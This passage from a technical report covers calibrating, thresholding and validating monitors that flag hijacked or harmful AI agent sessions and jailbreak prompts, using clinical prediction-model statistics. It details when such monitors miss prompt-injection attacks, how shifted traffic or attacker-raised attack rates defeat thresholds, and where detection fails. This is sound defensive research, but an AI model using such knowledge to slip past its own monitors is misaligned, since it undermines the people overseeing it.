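|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Nothing from the scores | The share of sessions that are harmful | No |
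| Shift the intercept | One number, a | A random labelled sample with some harmful sessions | No |
| Adjust intercept and slope | Two numbers, a and b | Enough harmful sessions to cover the range of scores | No, if b is positive |
| Refit | Every weight in the monitor | A new training set | Yes |

An intercept shift adds the same constant to every score in log-odds, which suits a monitor whose predicted odds are wrong by about the same factor at every score. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* describes such a case in medicine. The score predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In the Taiwanese data, its calibration slope was 0.90, not clearly different from 1, but its intercept was +0.71. The actual odds were therefore about twice the predicted odds, and adding 0.71 to every patient's log-odds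 would correct most of the error.

A slope adjustment corrects predicted risks that are too spread out or too bunched together. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a model for thyroid cancer that resists radioactive iodine kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 in patients from elsewhere, but its observed-to-expected ratio was 0.61 and its calibration slope was 0.30. With that slope, a hundredfold difference in predicted odds corresponds to about a fourfold difference in actual odds. No single constant can correct this, because the high risks have to come down by more than the low ones.

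Most of the effort in recalibrating a monitor goes into labelling sessions. If 2% of sessions are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 harmful ones, and the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, which is precise enough for a rough intercept. In their paper on large datasets, Riley and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 100 patients with the outcome for any external validation, and a later proposal of 200 for assessing calibration. At 2% prevalence, a company would have to label about 5,000 to 10,000 random sessions to find that many harmful ones.

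Refitting needs even more data. The regression with tool counts has over 100 weights and the recurrent network about 22,000 parameters, so refitting them on a few dozen local attacks would mostly fit chance patterns. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier finding that small updates, such as a new intercept, work better than re-estimating every coefficient. Small updates can also make calibration much more consistent across settings. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer model tested in eight countries. Researchers expected its calibration slope in a new country to fall between 0.41 and 1.58. After they re-estimated only the baseline death rate in each country, the expected range narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08.

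Refitting a model's intercept won't always correct its scores in a new setting. Swaminathan and colleagues list two dementia models that still understated low risks and overstated high ones after refitting. The models were developed on younger people, in whom weight and cholesterol are related to dementia differently. A monitor whose score rises when an agent sends files to an outside address would have the same problem at a site where such transfers are routine. Only new weights could account for that difference.

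### Why rescaling can't improve a ranking

AUROC compares harmful and harmless sessions in pairs, so it depends only on which score in each pair is higher. Adding a constant to both scores or multiplying both by a positive number doesn't change their order. The prevalence correction, the intercept shift and the slope adjustment do only this, so they leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, replaces the line with a step function that never decreases. It can make two different scores equal, but it can't reverse their order.

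Rescaling scores with a positive slope doesn't change how they rank sessions, so it couldn't have improved the five detectors that ranked AgentDojo sessions at chance after training on AgentDrift. A negative slope would have reversed the ranking, but even that would have raised the worst detector's AUROC only to 0.527.

Recalibration can make a monitor perfectly calibrated even if its scores are unrelated to harm. The fitted slope is then about zero, and every session gets the same predicted risk, for example 2%. The ratio of observed to expected harmful sessions (O/E) is 1, but the scores don't help reviewers choose which sessions to read. Anyone who sees a good calibration result after an update should also check the AUROC.

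Refitting a monitor changes its weights, which can change how it ranks sessions. The recurrent network ranked AgentDojo sessions fairly well after Abbasi and colleagues trained it on AgentDojo. A company can also change the overall ranking by correcting scores separately for each kind of session. If a monitor overstates risk in coding sessions but not in email sessions, lowering only the coding scores changes how coding sessions rank against email sessions. The order within each group stays the same, and the company needs labelled sessions from each group to make the correction.

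### How thresholds travel

Abbasi and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in its training data and never changed it. When they hid tool names in the AgentDrift test traces, false alarms rose steeply. The regression with tool counts flagged 19% of harmless sessions when every tool was known and 66% when none was. The recurrent network's false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%, while a version trained with randomly hidden names stayed between 5% and 7%.

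When all the tools are new, the regression adds the same constant to every score, which accounts for part of its error. An intercept shift could subtract this constant and correct the threshold, but it wouldn't improve the ranking. At a real site, some tools will be familiar and others won't, so the amount to subtract would differ from session to session.

Hiding tool names during training wouldn't solve the whole problem either. The step-embedding detector, which has no input for individual tools, still ranked sessions well in the held-out areas of work. But in medicine, coding and web sessions, harmless traces scored 5 to 7 units of log-odds higher than harmless training traces, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In banking and email, the threshold was instead too high, and recall fell from about 80% to 35% in banking and 62% in email. A new threshold for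 each area could have recovered much of that loss, because the ranking was still good.

Even the thresholds for AlignmentCheck, an untrained monitor, didn't transfer perfectly. When Abbasi and colleagues set the Llama version's threshold on AgentDojo instead of AgentDrift, its recall on AgentDojo fell by 7.5 percentage points and its false-positive rate fell by 6.4 points.

A company with no labels can still adjust its threshold by counting alerts. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled traces from each held-out area and set the threshold so that the detector flagged the same share of them as in the ordinary test. Without this adjustment, the regression's false-positive rate ranged from 50% to 72% across the separate areas. The adjustment lowered the average over the areas to between 22% and 31%. The recurrent network did much worse, with a recall of only 12% to 27% in a later analysis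 that assumed a 2% attack rate. Matching the alert rate limits how many sessions analysts have to read, but if the detector's ranking has become worse, fewer of those sessions are attacks.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, November 2026) tests DonkeyRail, a monitor meant to catch agents that pass planted instructions on to other agents. DonkeyRail compares the wording of an agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved, and raises an alert if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Xiao had two OpenAI models write email replies, and counted a reply as harmful if the next two agents in a chain carried out the planted instruction. For one of the models, GPT-6 Luna, the default threshold missed 8 of the 19 harmful replies and flagged 70 of the 192 harmless ones.

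Xiao then chose a stricter threshold for each model from 192 harmless replies, allowing at most three alerts. Neither threshold produced any alerts on those replies. On 192 new harmless replies, with different request templates and record formats, the thresholds flagged 15 from Luna (7.8%) and 69 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%). These increases are too large to be chance, because a true alert rate of even 2% would probably have produced at least one alert in the original 192. The stricter threshold also caught only 1 of Luna's 19 harmful replies.

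In an earlier run, where the calibration and test replies shared their templates, the stricter threshold raised no false alarms. The change of templates and formats therefore seems to matter, although Xiao can't tell which of the two was responsible. Half of the harmless requests also asked the agent to quote or reuse a text, which is the hardest case for a similarity monitor. The deeper problem is that DonkeyRail ranked Luna's harmful replies against its harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.64, so no threshold would have worked well.

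The error rate a developer publishes for a threshold may also be miscalculated. Xiao found that in all 21 published versions of DonkeyRail, the code had interpolated between points on a curve instead of counting alerts. For one version, interpolation gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, while a direct count gave 1.5%.

The largest comparison of curated and real traffic tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chat model to break its rules. These detectors judge single prompts rather than traces. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals and one that measures how unusual the text is, each on four chat models. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, MTK, the detector they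 studied most closely, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

Each threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that sampling error would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK also did better with an equally small sample of real users' prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

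MTK's high recall depended on a threshold that flagged about a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold using real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 3% and 5%, but average recall over twelve kinds of attack on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57%.

For one kind of attack, which appends a string of odd characters to the request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama 2 but caught only 11% of attacks at the new threshold. It would have caught all of them at a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%. When an attack's scores cluster just below the threshold like this, a small error in setting the threshold can make the monitor miss most attacks of that kind.

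### Conformal thresholds

A threshold that flagged 1% of past harmless sessions may flag more of the next ones, even at the same site. Conformal calibration limits this risk under one assumption. The company collects n sessions that it knows to be harmless and runs the finished monitor on them. For a new session with score s, it computes

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

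and flags the session if p is at most α, the highest false-positive rate it will accept.

With 999 harmless sessions and an α of 1%, the company flags a new session only if no more than 9 of the 999 scored at least as high. If the new session is harmless and comes from the same traffic, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 10 is 1%, or less if scores are tied. The method needs no harmful sessions, which is an advantage when they are rare. It needs at least 99 harmless ones for an α of 1%, because with fewer, the smallest possible p is above 1%.

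In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the method on emails, with phishing and spam as the harmful class. They compared it with an ordinary threshold chosen on a separate validation set, with a target of 1% false positives for both. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task and prompted the other two models.

| Model | Different scores it gave | False positives, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
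|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration kept all three models under the 1% target, but GPT-4o lost a third of its recall. GPT-4o gave so few distinct scores that the only options near the target were 1.5% and 0.1%, and Bista and colleagues would not deploy it at 0.1%. The method picks a safe threshold from those the scores allow and does not change the ranking.

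The 1% is also an average over the samples a company might have collected. With 100 calibration emails, BERT's false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points around a mean of 0.6%, so some samples gave well over 1%. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 emails. They add that emails known to be harmless are not a random sample of harmless emails. For example, if a company calibrates only on sessions that its monitor never flagged, the scores will be too low, and so will the threshold.

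The assumption behind the guarantee, called exchangeability, is roughly that the old and new harmless sessions could be shuffled together without changing anything a statistician could measure. It fails when a monitor moves to another site, and the guarantee weakens by a known amount. If ε is the total variation distance between the old and new harmless traffic, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of sessions, then

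false-positive rate ≤ α + ε.

Suppose 5% of the harmless sessions at the new site are of a new kind, and the rest are the usual mix. ε is then 0.05, and the limit rises from 1% to 6% because the monitor might flag every session of the new kind. If the two sites share almost no tools or wording, as with AgentDrift and AgentDojo, ε is close to 1, so the limit is close to 100% and the guarantee is useless.

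This is a worst case, and the actual loss can be much smaller. When Bista and colleagues calibrated on business emails from Enron and tested on harmless emails from the SpamAssassin collection, BERT's false-positive rate was 2.1% at a target of 1%. With the two sources swapped, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions. These two sources probably differ a lot, because a simple classifier could tell the study's sources apart by their text 97.7% of the time. The loss could be larger for agent traces, because sessions from two companies can differ in their tools, agents and log formats as well as in their wording.

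### Verdicts and scores near 0 and 1

All these methods need a monitor that gives a range of scores. If a monitor answers only yes or no, a company can only estimate the risk of an attack after each answer in its own setting. With AlignmentCheck's released rule on Llama and a 2% attack rate, for example, a flagged AgentDojo session would have about a 10% risk of being hijacked and an unflagged one about 0.25%. Those estimates are useful to an analyst, but an analyst who wants half as many alerts can't get there by adjusting a threshold.

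Some monitors return scores that are hardly more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before judging a chat model's answer, which may be about an image. When it reached a verdict, 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. If more than 1% of harmless answers share the top score, flagging every answer with that score exceeds the limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

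Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, produces its verdict in a single step, and its scores are spread between 0 and 1. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by one constant, reduced the gap to 1.5 points. It cannot change scores of exactly 0 or 1, and it did very little for Claude's 11 distinct scores in the email test, where both temperature scaling and isotonic regression led to the same decisions as the original scores.

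Averaging a monitor's scores over several runs can allow a finer choice of threshold. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and recall at the conformal threshold rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false positives still at 0.5%. This required three calls instead of one. Breaking ties at random also raised recall, to 80%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random draw, which would be hard to explain to a user whose action the monitor blocked.

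When a vendor provides only verdicts, a company could build its own model to predict which ones are wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained such models for three open guards on labelled safety datasets and tested them on datasets left out of training. The best model ranked right decisions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Its confidence scores were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and the other models were no better calibrated. Such a model can help choose which verdicts a person should review, but a company can't use its scores to estimate the guard's accuracy.

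### The case against recalibrating by reflex

Swaminathan and colleagues object to the common practice in medical research of recalibrating a model as soon as its risk estimates look wrong, without finding out why. They imagine that Hospital A has developed a model to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. The model's estimates are wrong at Hospital B because pathologists there examine tissue differently. Recalibration makes the model fit Hospital B, but if most hospitals work like A, the original is better almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt A's method, the original will soon be better there too.

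The counterpart for a monitor might be a change in logging. In the regressions trained on AgentDrift, short tool results raise the score. If a company's software cuts results off, harmless sessions will score higher and cause more false alarms. The company could raise the threshold to bring the alert rate back to normal. But when a software update later restored the full results, every score would drop, and the raised threshold would miss attacks that the original one would have caught. Repairing the log instead of raising the threshold would avoid this.

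Knowing what caused a model's error at one site can also help at others. A prostate cancer model understated risk in ordinary clinics, and researchers traced part of the error to how doctors record family history. The study behind the model had asked every participant about relatives with cancer, while clinics tend to note only the striking cases. The same explanation applies to any clinic that records family history this way, without new data from each one. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, so validating a model separately at each would be impractical. A vendor whose monitor runs at thousands of small firms faces a similar problem.

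Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, are more permissive. They advise researchers to consider recalibration whenever there is evidence that it would make a model meaningfully more useful. Swaminathan and colleagues also accept recalibration, but they want an investigation first, while recognizing that data and time may allow only a partial one. For a monitor that flags 66% of harmless sessions, waiting for a full explanation isn't realistic. A sensible compromise is to move the threshold at once, record the change as temporary, and keep looking for the cause.

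The objection is strongest against automatic adjustment without labels, because an attacker may have caused the change. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions. If attacks make up 1% of sessions, it flags about 1.8% of all sessions. If attacks rise to 5%, it should flag about 5%. A company that keeps resetting the threshold to hold alerts at 1.8% would see no increase, and it could catch at most 36% of the attacks.

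## Estimating performance at a site not yet tested

Once a company has labelled some of its own sessions, it can check a monitor's scores and adjust the threshold. While it is still deciding whether to use the monitor, it has only results from other sites. It needs results from several of them to see how much performance varies. Medical researchers use this variation to estimate the range of performance to expect at a new hospital. The same method works for monitors, but the range can be badly wrong if the new site is unlike the ones already tested.

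### Pooling results from several sites

Suppose testers run one monitor, unchanged, at several sites and get an AUROC from each. The usual method is random-effects meta-analysis, which combines these results while allowing the true performance to differ between sites. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) sets out the calculation for clinical models.

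The tester first converts each AUROC to log-odds:

yᵢ = ln(AUROCᵢ / (1 − AUROCᵢ)).

AUROC values are converted first because the later steps assume a symmetrical, normal distribution. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a site can fall much further below an average of 0.9 than it can rise above it. In simulations, Snell and colleagues found that the spread between studies was closer to normal after the conversion. They also tested QRISK2, a model that predicts heart disease and stroke, at 25 general practices. The expected AUROC range for a new practice was 0.69 to 0.97 without the conversion and 0.67 to 0.92 with it. For ratios of observed to expected events, they recommend taking the logarithm.

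The next step separates real differences between sites from sampling error. The model is

yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, sᵢ²) and μᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²),

where μᵢ is the true value at site i, sᵢ is the sampling error of that site's result, μ is the average over all such sites, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values. If the results vary more than their sampling errors can explain, the estimate of τ is above zero.

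The tester then averages the results, giving each site a weight of 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). Bigger tests count for more, but when τ is large the weights are nearly equal, because even an enormous test provides information about only one site. The average has a standard error, SE, and two intervals follow from it:

confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, with k − 1 degrees of freedom for the first interval and k − 2 for the second. It is larger when there are fewer sites, to allow for the uncertainty in τ. Snell and colleagues also apply a small correction to SE in the confidence interval. Finally, the tester converts the results back to the AUROC scale.

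The confidence interval gives the uncertainty about average performance across sites. A company choosing a monitor needs a range for one particular site, which may be well above or below the average. The prediction interval provides this range by including τ. Testing more sites shrinks SE toward zero but does not reduce τ. Riley and colleagues show the difference with QRISK2 at 364 general practices. The average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, about seventeen times as wide.

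### Two clinical models tested in many places

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight published models on 46,914 hospital patients from 18 countries. One of them, the Wang clinical model, predicts death in hospital from age and any history of high blood pressure or heart disease. They tested it in 24 cohorts, each from one hospital, one earlier study or one country.

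| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Observed deaths / expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.52–0.82 | 0.23–1.89 |

The model's developers had reported an AUROC of 0.88 in their development data and 0.83 in their own validation. Both are well above the average of 0.77, though 0.83 is inside the prediction interval.

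The second row matters more to a hospital that wants to use the model's predicted risks. If the model predicts 100 deaths among a new hospital's patients, the expected number based on the average is about 65, but the prediction interval runs from 23 to 189. Although the confidence interval for the average lies entirely below 1, scaling down the model's predictions everywhere would increase the error at hospitals where it already predicts too few deaths.

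Part of the average error could come from the model's intercept, which de Jong and colleagues had to approximate because the developers had not published it. But a wrong intercept would shift the ratio in the same direction in every cohort, so it is unlikely to explain an eightfold range.

The average can completely hide this variation, as it does for the Xie model in the same study. That model's average ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1, but its prediction interval was 0.21 to 4.28.

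The same thing happened with a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that Riley and colleagues describe. Researchers tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 19% of whom had a clot. For every 100 patients with a clot, the model predicted 102 on average, with a confidence interval of 79 to 132. The prediction interval for the same figure in a new population was 38 to 272. The AUROC varied much less, with a prediction interval of 0.64 to 0.73, which is mediocre for a diagnostic model. Riley and colleagues concluded that the model was inadequate without recalibration or more predictors.

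In both examples the ranking of patients was more stable than the level of risk. Van Calster and colleagues consider this typical of clinical models. If the same holds for monitors, a monitor's false alarm rate could change between sites even if its AUROC stays fairly steady.

### A rough interval for AlignmentCheck

Abbasi and colleagues report the AUROC of AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 separately for each of AgentDrift's five areas of work, which is enough to calculate a rough prediction interval for that monitor. We calculated the log-odds and intervals below ourselves.

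| Area of work | AUROC | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.829 | 1.58 |
| Coding | 0.855 | 1.77 |
| Banking | 0.864 | 1.85 |
| Email | 0.890 | 2.09 |
| Web | 0.925 | 2.51 |

The log-odds have a mean of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The mean corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88. The standard error is 0.36/√5, or 0.16, which gives a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.92 on the AUROC scale.

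For a sixth area, the simplest interval treats the five values as a plain sample and asks where the next one will fall:

1.96 ± 2.78 × 0.36 × √(1 + 1/5).

This gives an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.95. The multiplier of 2.78 comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the usual number for a plain sample of five. The formula from Snell and colleagues uses three degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 3.18 and widens the interval to 0.67–0.96.

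A monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 is far less useful than one with 0.95, so the interval leaves the monitor's usefulness in a new area quite uncertain. The interval is wide partly because only five areas were tested. But if the spread across areas stayed the same, testing hundreds more would narrow the interval only to about 0.78 to 0.93.

In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers also report how often they expect a result beyond a threshold that matters in practice. If a company needs an AUROC of at least 0.80, the same assumptions give about an 11% chance that a new area would fall short. That figure is probably easier to use in a decision than an interval.

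The calculation is crude because it gives each area equal weight and counts sampling error as real differences between areas. Sampling error matters little here, because each AUROC comes from more than 1,500 sessions. We estimate that it makes up only about 5% of the variance.

Having only five areas is a bigger problem. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses and counted how often the standard 95% prediction interval contained the result of a new study. The interval contained the new result 95% of the time when there were five studies of similar size with large real differences between them, a case the AgentDrift areas resemble. When the real differences were only about as large as the sampling error, the interval contained the new result 93% of the time with five studies and 88% with ten.

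Even then, 95% is an average over many meta-analyses. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against assuming that any single published interval covers 95% of new studies. When a meta-analysis includes few studies, most intervals cover nearly all new studies, but some cover far too few because the included studies happened to be alike. For the simple formula above and five areas, we calculate that at least one interval in twenty would cover less than 80% of new areas, and nobody can tell from the five results whether their interval is one of these.

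Statisticians are working on better prediction intervals for small numbers of studies. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, report that their intervals typically reach 95% coverage with more than three studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) proposes another method, which improved or maintained coverage in simulations with only modestly wider intervals. Either method could replace the simple formula, but it would not add information about kinds of site that nobody has tested.

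The main weakness of the AlignmentCheck interval is that one language model wrote all five areas, so the interval is for a sixth area written in the same way. A company's own agents would differ from the five areas much more than the areas differ from one another. AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo, 0.930, is inside the interval, but the interval is wide enough to include most respectable results.

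The interval also covers only the ranking, not the rate of false alerts. AlignmentCheck on Claude flagged 31% of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift but only 4% of those in AgentDojo. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the AgentDrift rate would produce about 307 false alerts per 1,000 sessions and the AgentDojo rate about 37. The average of the two rates, about 18%, is far from both. Two results are also too few for a prediction interval, because the standard formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom and is undefined when that is zero.

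False-positive rates are easier to estimate than recall, because harmless sessions are plentiful at every site. A vendor with thirty customers could label a few hundred randomly chosen sessions from each, convert the thirty false-positive rates to log-odds and calculate a prediction interval for the next customer's rate. An interval for recall would need many harmful sessions from each customer, and most customers won't have that many.

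### Leaving out one site at a time

The pooling described so far assumes a finished monitor. A developer who is still training one can estimate how it will transfer by leaving out each site in turn, as Fomin and Jiao and Anderson did with whole collections. Medical researchers call this internal-external cross-validation. In guidance on models built with data from several hospitals or studies, Debray and colleagues consider it more informative than a random split. A random-effects meta-analysis of the results from each site can then give a prediction interval.

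Riley and colleagues recommend training the final model on all the sites if performance is adequate at each one when it is left out. This leaves no site for testing the final model. The cross-validation results are evidence about the training procedure, so the developer has to assume that adding one more site to the training data does no harm. Each round also needs enough data for both training and testing, because otherwise a bad result may only mean that the training set was too small. With data from hundreds of sites, Riley and colleagues suggest instead setting aside 20 or more for testing, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of settings.

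Good ranking at held-out sites doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the combination on another database. Combining the models improved the ranking of patients there, but the risk estimates remained poor.

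Developers usually do some tuning on a prompted monitor, even though there is no training to repeat. They could choose the prompt's wording and the threshold using all sites but one, then measure the error rates at the remaining site.

### When the new site is unlike the others

Every prediction interval assumes that the new site is like a random draw from the same population as the sites tested. Snell and colleagues describe the interval as a range for a "new but similar" study. This is probably the method's assumption that fails most easily for agent monitors, and the experiments by Abbasi and colleagues show how badly it fails.

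Holding out one area of AgentDrift at a time gave five AUROCs for each trained detector. We can use the simple formula to turn these into an interval for a sixth area and compare that interval with the detector's result on AgentDojo. The intervals are again our own calculation.

| Detector | Average over held-out areas | 95% prediction interval | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, session features | 0.84 | 0.67–0.93 | 0.482 |
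| Logistic regression, session features and tool counts | 0.80 | 0.59–0.92 | 0.473 |
| Recurrent network | 0.69 | 0.56–0.80 | 0.513 |
| Step embeddings (DriftNet design) | 0.94 | 0.83–0.98 | 0.481 |
| Word counts | 0.99 | 0.94–0.998 | 0.520 |

All five AgentDojo results fall below their intervals. The interval for word counts is the narrowest and the furthest from its AgentDojo result, because the giveaway wording was equally useful in every area of AgentDrift. Consistent results across sites are reassuring only if the sites don't share whatever the monitor has wrongly learned to rely on.

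AgentDojo was not drawn from AgentDrift's areas, so the formula isn't at fault. But a company's own traffic isn't drawn from them either. A vendor could test a monitor on five public collections of synthetic traces and publish an interval that was statistically correct but had almost no bearing on any customer's traffic.

A sample of real sites can also be unrepresentative. Riley and colleagues note that studies whose researchers share patient data may not be typical of all studies. Similarly, companies that let a vendor label their sessions might have tidier logs, clearer rules or less sensitive work than companies that refuse.

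The unit of analysis also has to match the unit the decision is about. Some of the 24 covid-19 cohorts were single hospitals, and others combined patients from a whole country. An interval built from national averages would be too narrow for a single hospital, because hospitals within a country also differ. Similarly, an interval for a company's overall performance may be too narrow for one of its departments.

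### Using what is known about the new site

A company usually knows something about its own site, such as which tools its agents call. Meta-regression uses this kind of knowledge to explain part of the spread between sites. With tool coverage κ as the explanation, the model for site i is

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁κᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where uᵢ is the real difference that coverage doesn't explain and eᵢ is sampling error. The company puts its own coverage into the fitted equation and gets an estimate for sites like its own. If coverage explains much of the spread, uᵢ varies less than the original differences did, and the prediction interval is narrower.

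Riley and colleagues give two medical examples. In an analysis of a heart disease model, the AUROC was about 0.05 higher for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages, since patients of more varied ages are easier to rank. QRISK2 ranked patients less well at practices with older patients and more smokers. The second finding is harder to interpret because the patients at those practices may have been more alike, or age and smoking may have had a different effect there.

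Meta-regression can also make comparisons between models fairer. De Jong and colleagues could test the Wang model in 24 cohorts but another model, the 4C Mortality Score, in only six, because the other cohorts lacked some of its inputs. They therefore fitted one meta-regression to all the results, with country and model as predictors, and estimated how each model would perform in each country. The 4C score ranked patients best, and no model was well calibrated in every country. Comparisons between monitors have the same problem when developers test them on different collections, because an easy collection can make an ordinary monitor look good.

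A meta-regression needs sites that differ in the feature of interest. The five held-out areas of AgentDrift cannot show the effect of tool coverage, because coverage was zero in all of them. The experiment that hid tool names did vary coverage, but only on a single set of traces. We drew a straight line, on the log-odds scale, through that experiment's results for the regression with tool counts. The line predicts an AUROC of about 0.79 at 7.5% coverage, the level on AgentDojo. The detector actually scored 0.473 there, so some other difference evidently mattered more than coverage.

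With few sites, a feature can also easily seem, by chance, to explain the results. A tester with eight sites and ten possible explanations will probably find one that fits. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to name the likely causes in advance.

Another approach is to measure how closely the new site resembles the old one overall. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at each hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, then tested each model at the other hospitals. They analyzed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each group.

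They measured calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed risk. They measured the difference between hospitals in two ways: by comparing the full distributions of patient characteristics and outcomes, and by taking the difference in the share of patients still free of cancer after five years. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure of difference and the calibration error.

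| Difference between hospitals | Surgery alone | Surgery and chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics and outcomes | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Five-year outcome only | 0.80 | 0.74 |

At Johns Hopkins Hospital, 22% of the surgery-alone patients were free of cancer after five years. The models trained there had an average error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where the figures were 25% and 24%. In Graz, where the figure was 62%, the error was nearly 0.35. If the researchers had tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, the models would have seemed to work everywhere.

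Part of this result follows almost directly from the difference in relapse rates. A model trained where 78% of patients relapse will tend to predict high risks elsewhere, so it is likely to be far off where only 38% do. Both measures also need outcomes from the new hospital, which could use them to recalibrate the model or test it directly. The correlations are still useful for choosing among published models when a hospital knows its overall relapse rate but has too little data to do more. In the surgery-alone group, the models from the most similar hospital always had the lowest or second-lowest error.

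A company considering a monitor often doesn't know its own rate of harm, so it may not be able to use the simpler measure. It can compare tools, tasks and session lengths without any labels, but Bertsimas and colleagues did not test whether such features are enough alone. Their result also concerns calibration, and a well-calibrated model may still be of little use. The models trained in Graz were well calibrated for surgery-alone patients at the Cleveland Clinic, but one model's risk estimates for most of these patients fell between about 20% and 45%, too narrow a range to help doctors choose who needed more treatment.

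### Reporting results site by site

None of these calculations is possible if a developer publishes only one pooled figure. TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist explained by Debray and colleagues, is for studies of prediction models that use data from several hospitals, practices or earlier studies. Its items include reporting both overall performance and how performance varied between these sources. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* recommends examining the consistency of calibration and ranking together, since one can vary little between sources while the other varies widely.

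A report along these lines for a monitor would give the number of sites, how the developer chose them and how many refused. For each site, it would give the number of sessions and of harmful sessions, the agents and tools, the definition of harm, any differences in logging, and the monitor's AUROC, recall and false-positive rate. If there were enough sites, it would add a prediction interval for each measure. If the developer recalibrated the monitor, it would include the intervals before and after.

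Riley and colleagues also suggest plotting each site's AUROC against its number of events when there are too many sites to list. AUROCs from small sites vary more by chance, so the plot includes limits that widen as sites get smaller. Chance alone should put about 5% of sites outside 95% limits, but those well below the lower limit are worth investigating. A vendor could use such a plot to find the customers for whom its monitor works worst and check whether they share an unusual tool or log format.

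## Checking and updating a monitor where it will be used

Results from other sites can show that a monitor is worth trying, but a company needs to test it on its own sessions to learn how well it works for them. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital run a local validation study before it starts using a clinical model, with further checks over time. A company can do the same for a monitor by defining harm, logging the monitor's verdicts without blocking anything, labeling a sample of sessions, estimating the error rates, and setting the threshold. It can then repeat the check when something changes.

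### A local validation, step by step

The company first writes down what counts as harm, with examples from its own work and rules for borderline cases. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two people sort 300 agent traces into normal ones and five kinds of anomaly, such as writing to an outside system before checking the facts. The two disagreed on 26 traces, and written rules settled 18 of them.

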